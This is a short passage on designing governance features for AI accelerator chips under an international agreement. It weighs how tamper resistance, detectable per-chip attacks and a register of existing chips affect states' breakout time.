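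How a feature resists attack matters more to its designer than how many months it takes to defeat. A feature gives other parties time to respond if attackers have to work on every chip and their work leaves marks that an inspector can recognise. If defeating the feature depends on solving a single hard problem, a state could solve it before the agreement takes effect, and other parties might have no time to respond.

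The order of spending also matters, because a secure new chip takes at least two years to develop and the chips sold before then will have no governance features to defeat. During those years, a register of existing accelerators, backed by inspections, would add more breakout time than a stronger enclosure.
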